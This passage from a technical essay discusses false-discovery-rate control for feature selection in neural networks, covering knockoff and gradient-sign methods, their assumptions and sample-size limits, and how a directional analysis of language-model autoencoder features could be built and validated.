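Replacing logistic regression with a more flexible model would not fix the knockoffs. Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, measure importance by the penalty strength needed to shrink a network's weights to zero. They also use equicorrelated knockoffs that match only covariances, and select features without assigning signs to their effects.

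Instead of using knockoffs, Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, trains one network on each half of the data. For each network, the method adds up the gradient of the output with respect to each input. An input gets a positive score if its two sums have the same sign and a negative score otherwise. Irrelevant inputs should be equally likely to get either, so the method can again estimate the number of false findings from the negative scores. Sawaya proves that, for very many inputs, this controls the FDR, though not the directional FDR.

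The proof requires the distribution of the inputs to stay the same under certain rotations, which excludes discrete values and some forms of correlation. Autoencoder features don't meet this condition because many of their values are exactly zero. The method can also miss an input whose gradients have opposite signs on different texts, because they cancel when summed. It also needs a lot of data. With 500 normally distributed inputs, it found 83–100% of the relevant ones from 2,000 observations, depending on the type of network, but only 19–64% from 1,000 and at most 6% from 500.

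### What a directional version would need

The Pythia study had 4,096 sentences for 512 features, well above the 1,024 that the directional theorem requires. A researcher could therefore use the linear-model construction, which allows sparse features, but would have to replace the yes-or-no label with a numerical outcome for which a linear model is plausible. One candidate is the gap between the language model's logits for "positive" and "negative" when it is prompted for a verdict on the review. This would also tie the findings to the model's own output. The results would then depend mainly on the assumption that the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, which the researcher should check on the residuals.

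To keep the human labels, the researcher would need knockoffs that reproduce the features' zeros and the way features fire together. Unlabeled text is plentiful enough to estimate this joint distribution, and Barber and colleagues cite good results from generating knockoffs with neural networks. A simple test is to simulate outcomes that depend on a known subset of the real features, run the whole procedure, and count the false findings. Even if the procedure passes, its guarantee would cover only which features are informative, not the directions of their effects.

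Both versions still describe only associations. To claim that a feature raises or lowers the model's output, the researcher has to ablate or steer the selected features on new prompts. These experiments also provide the estimates needed for intervals.
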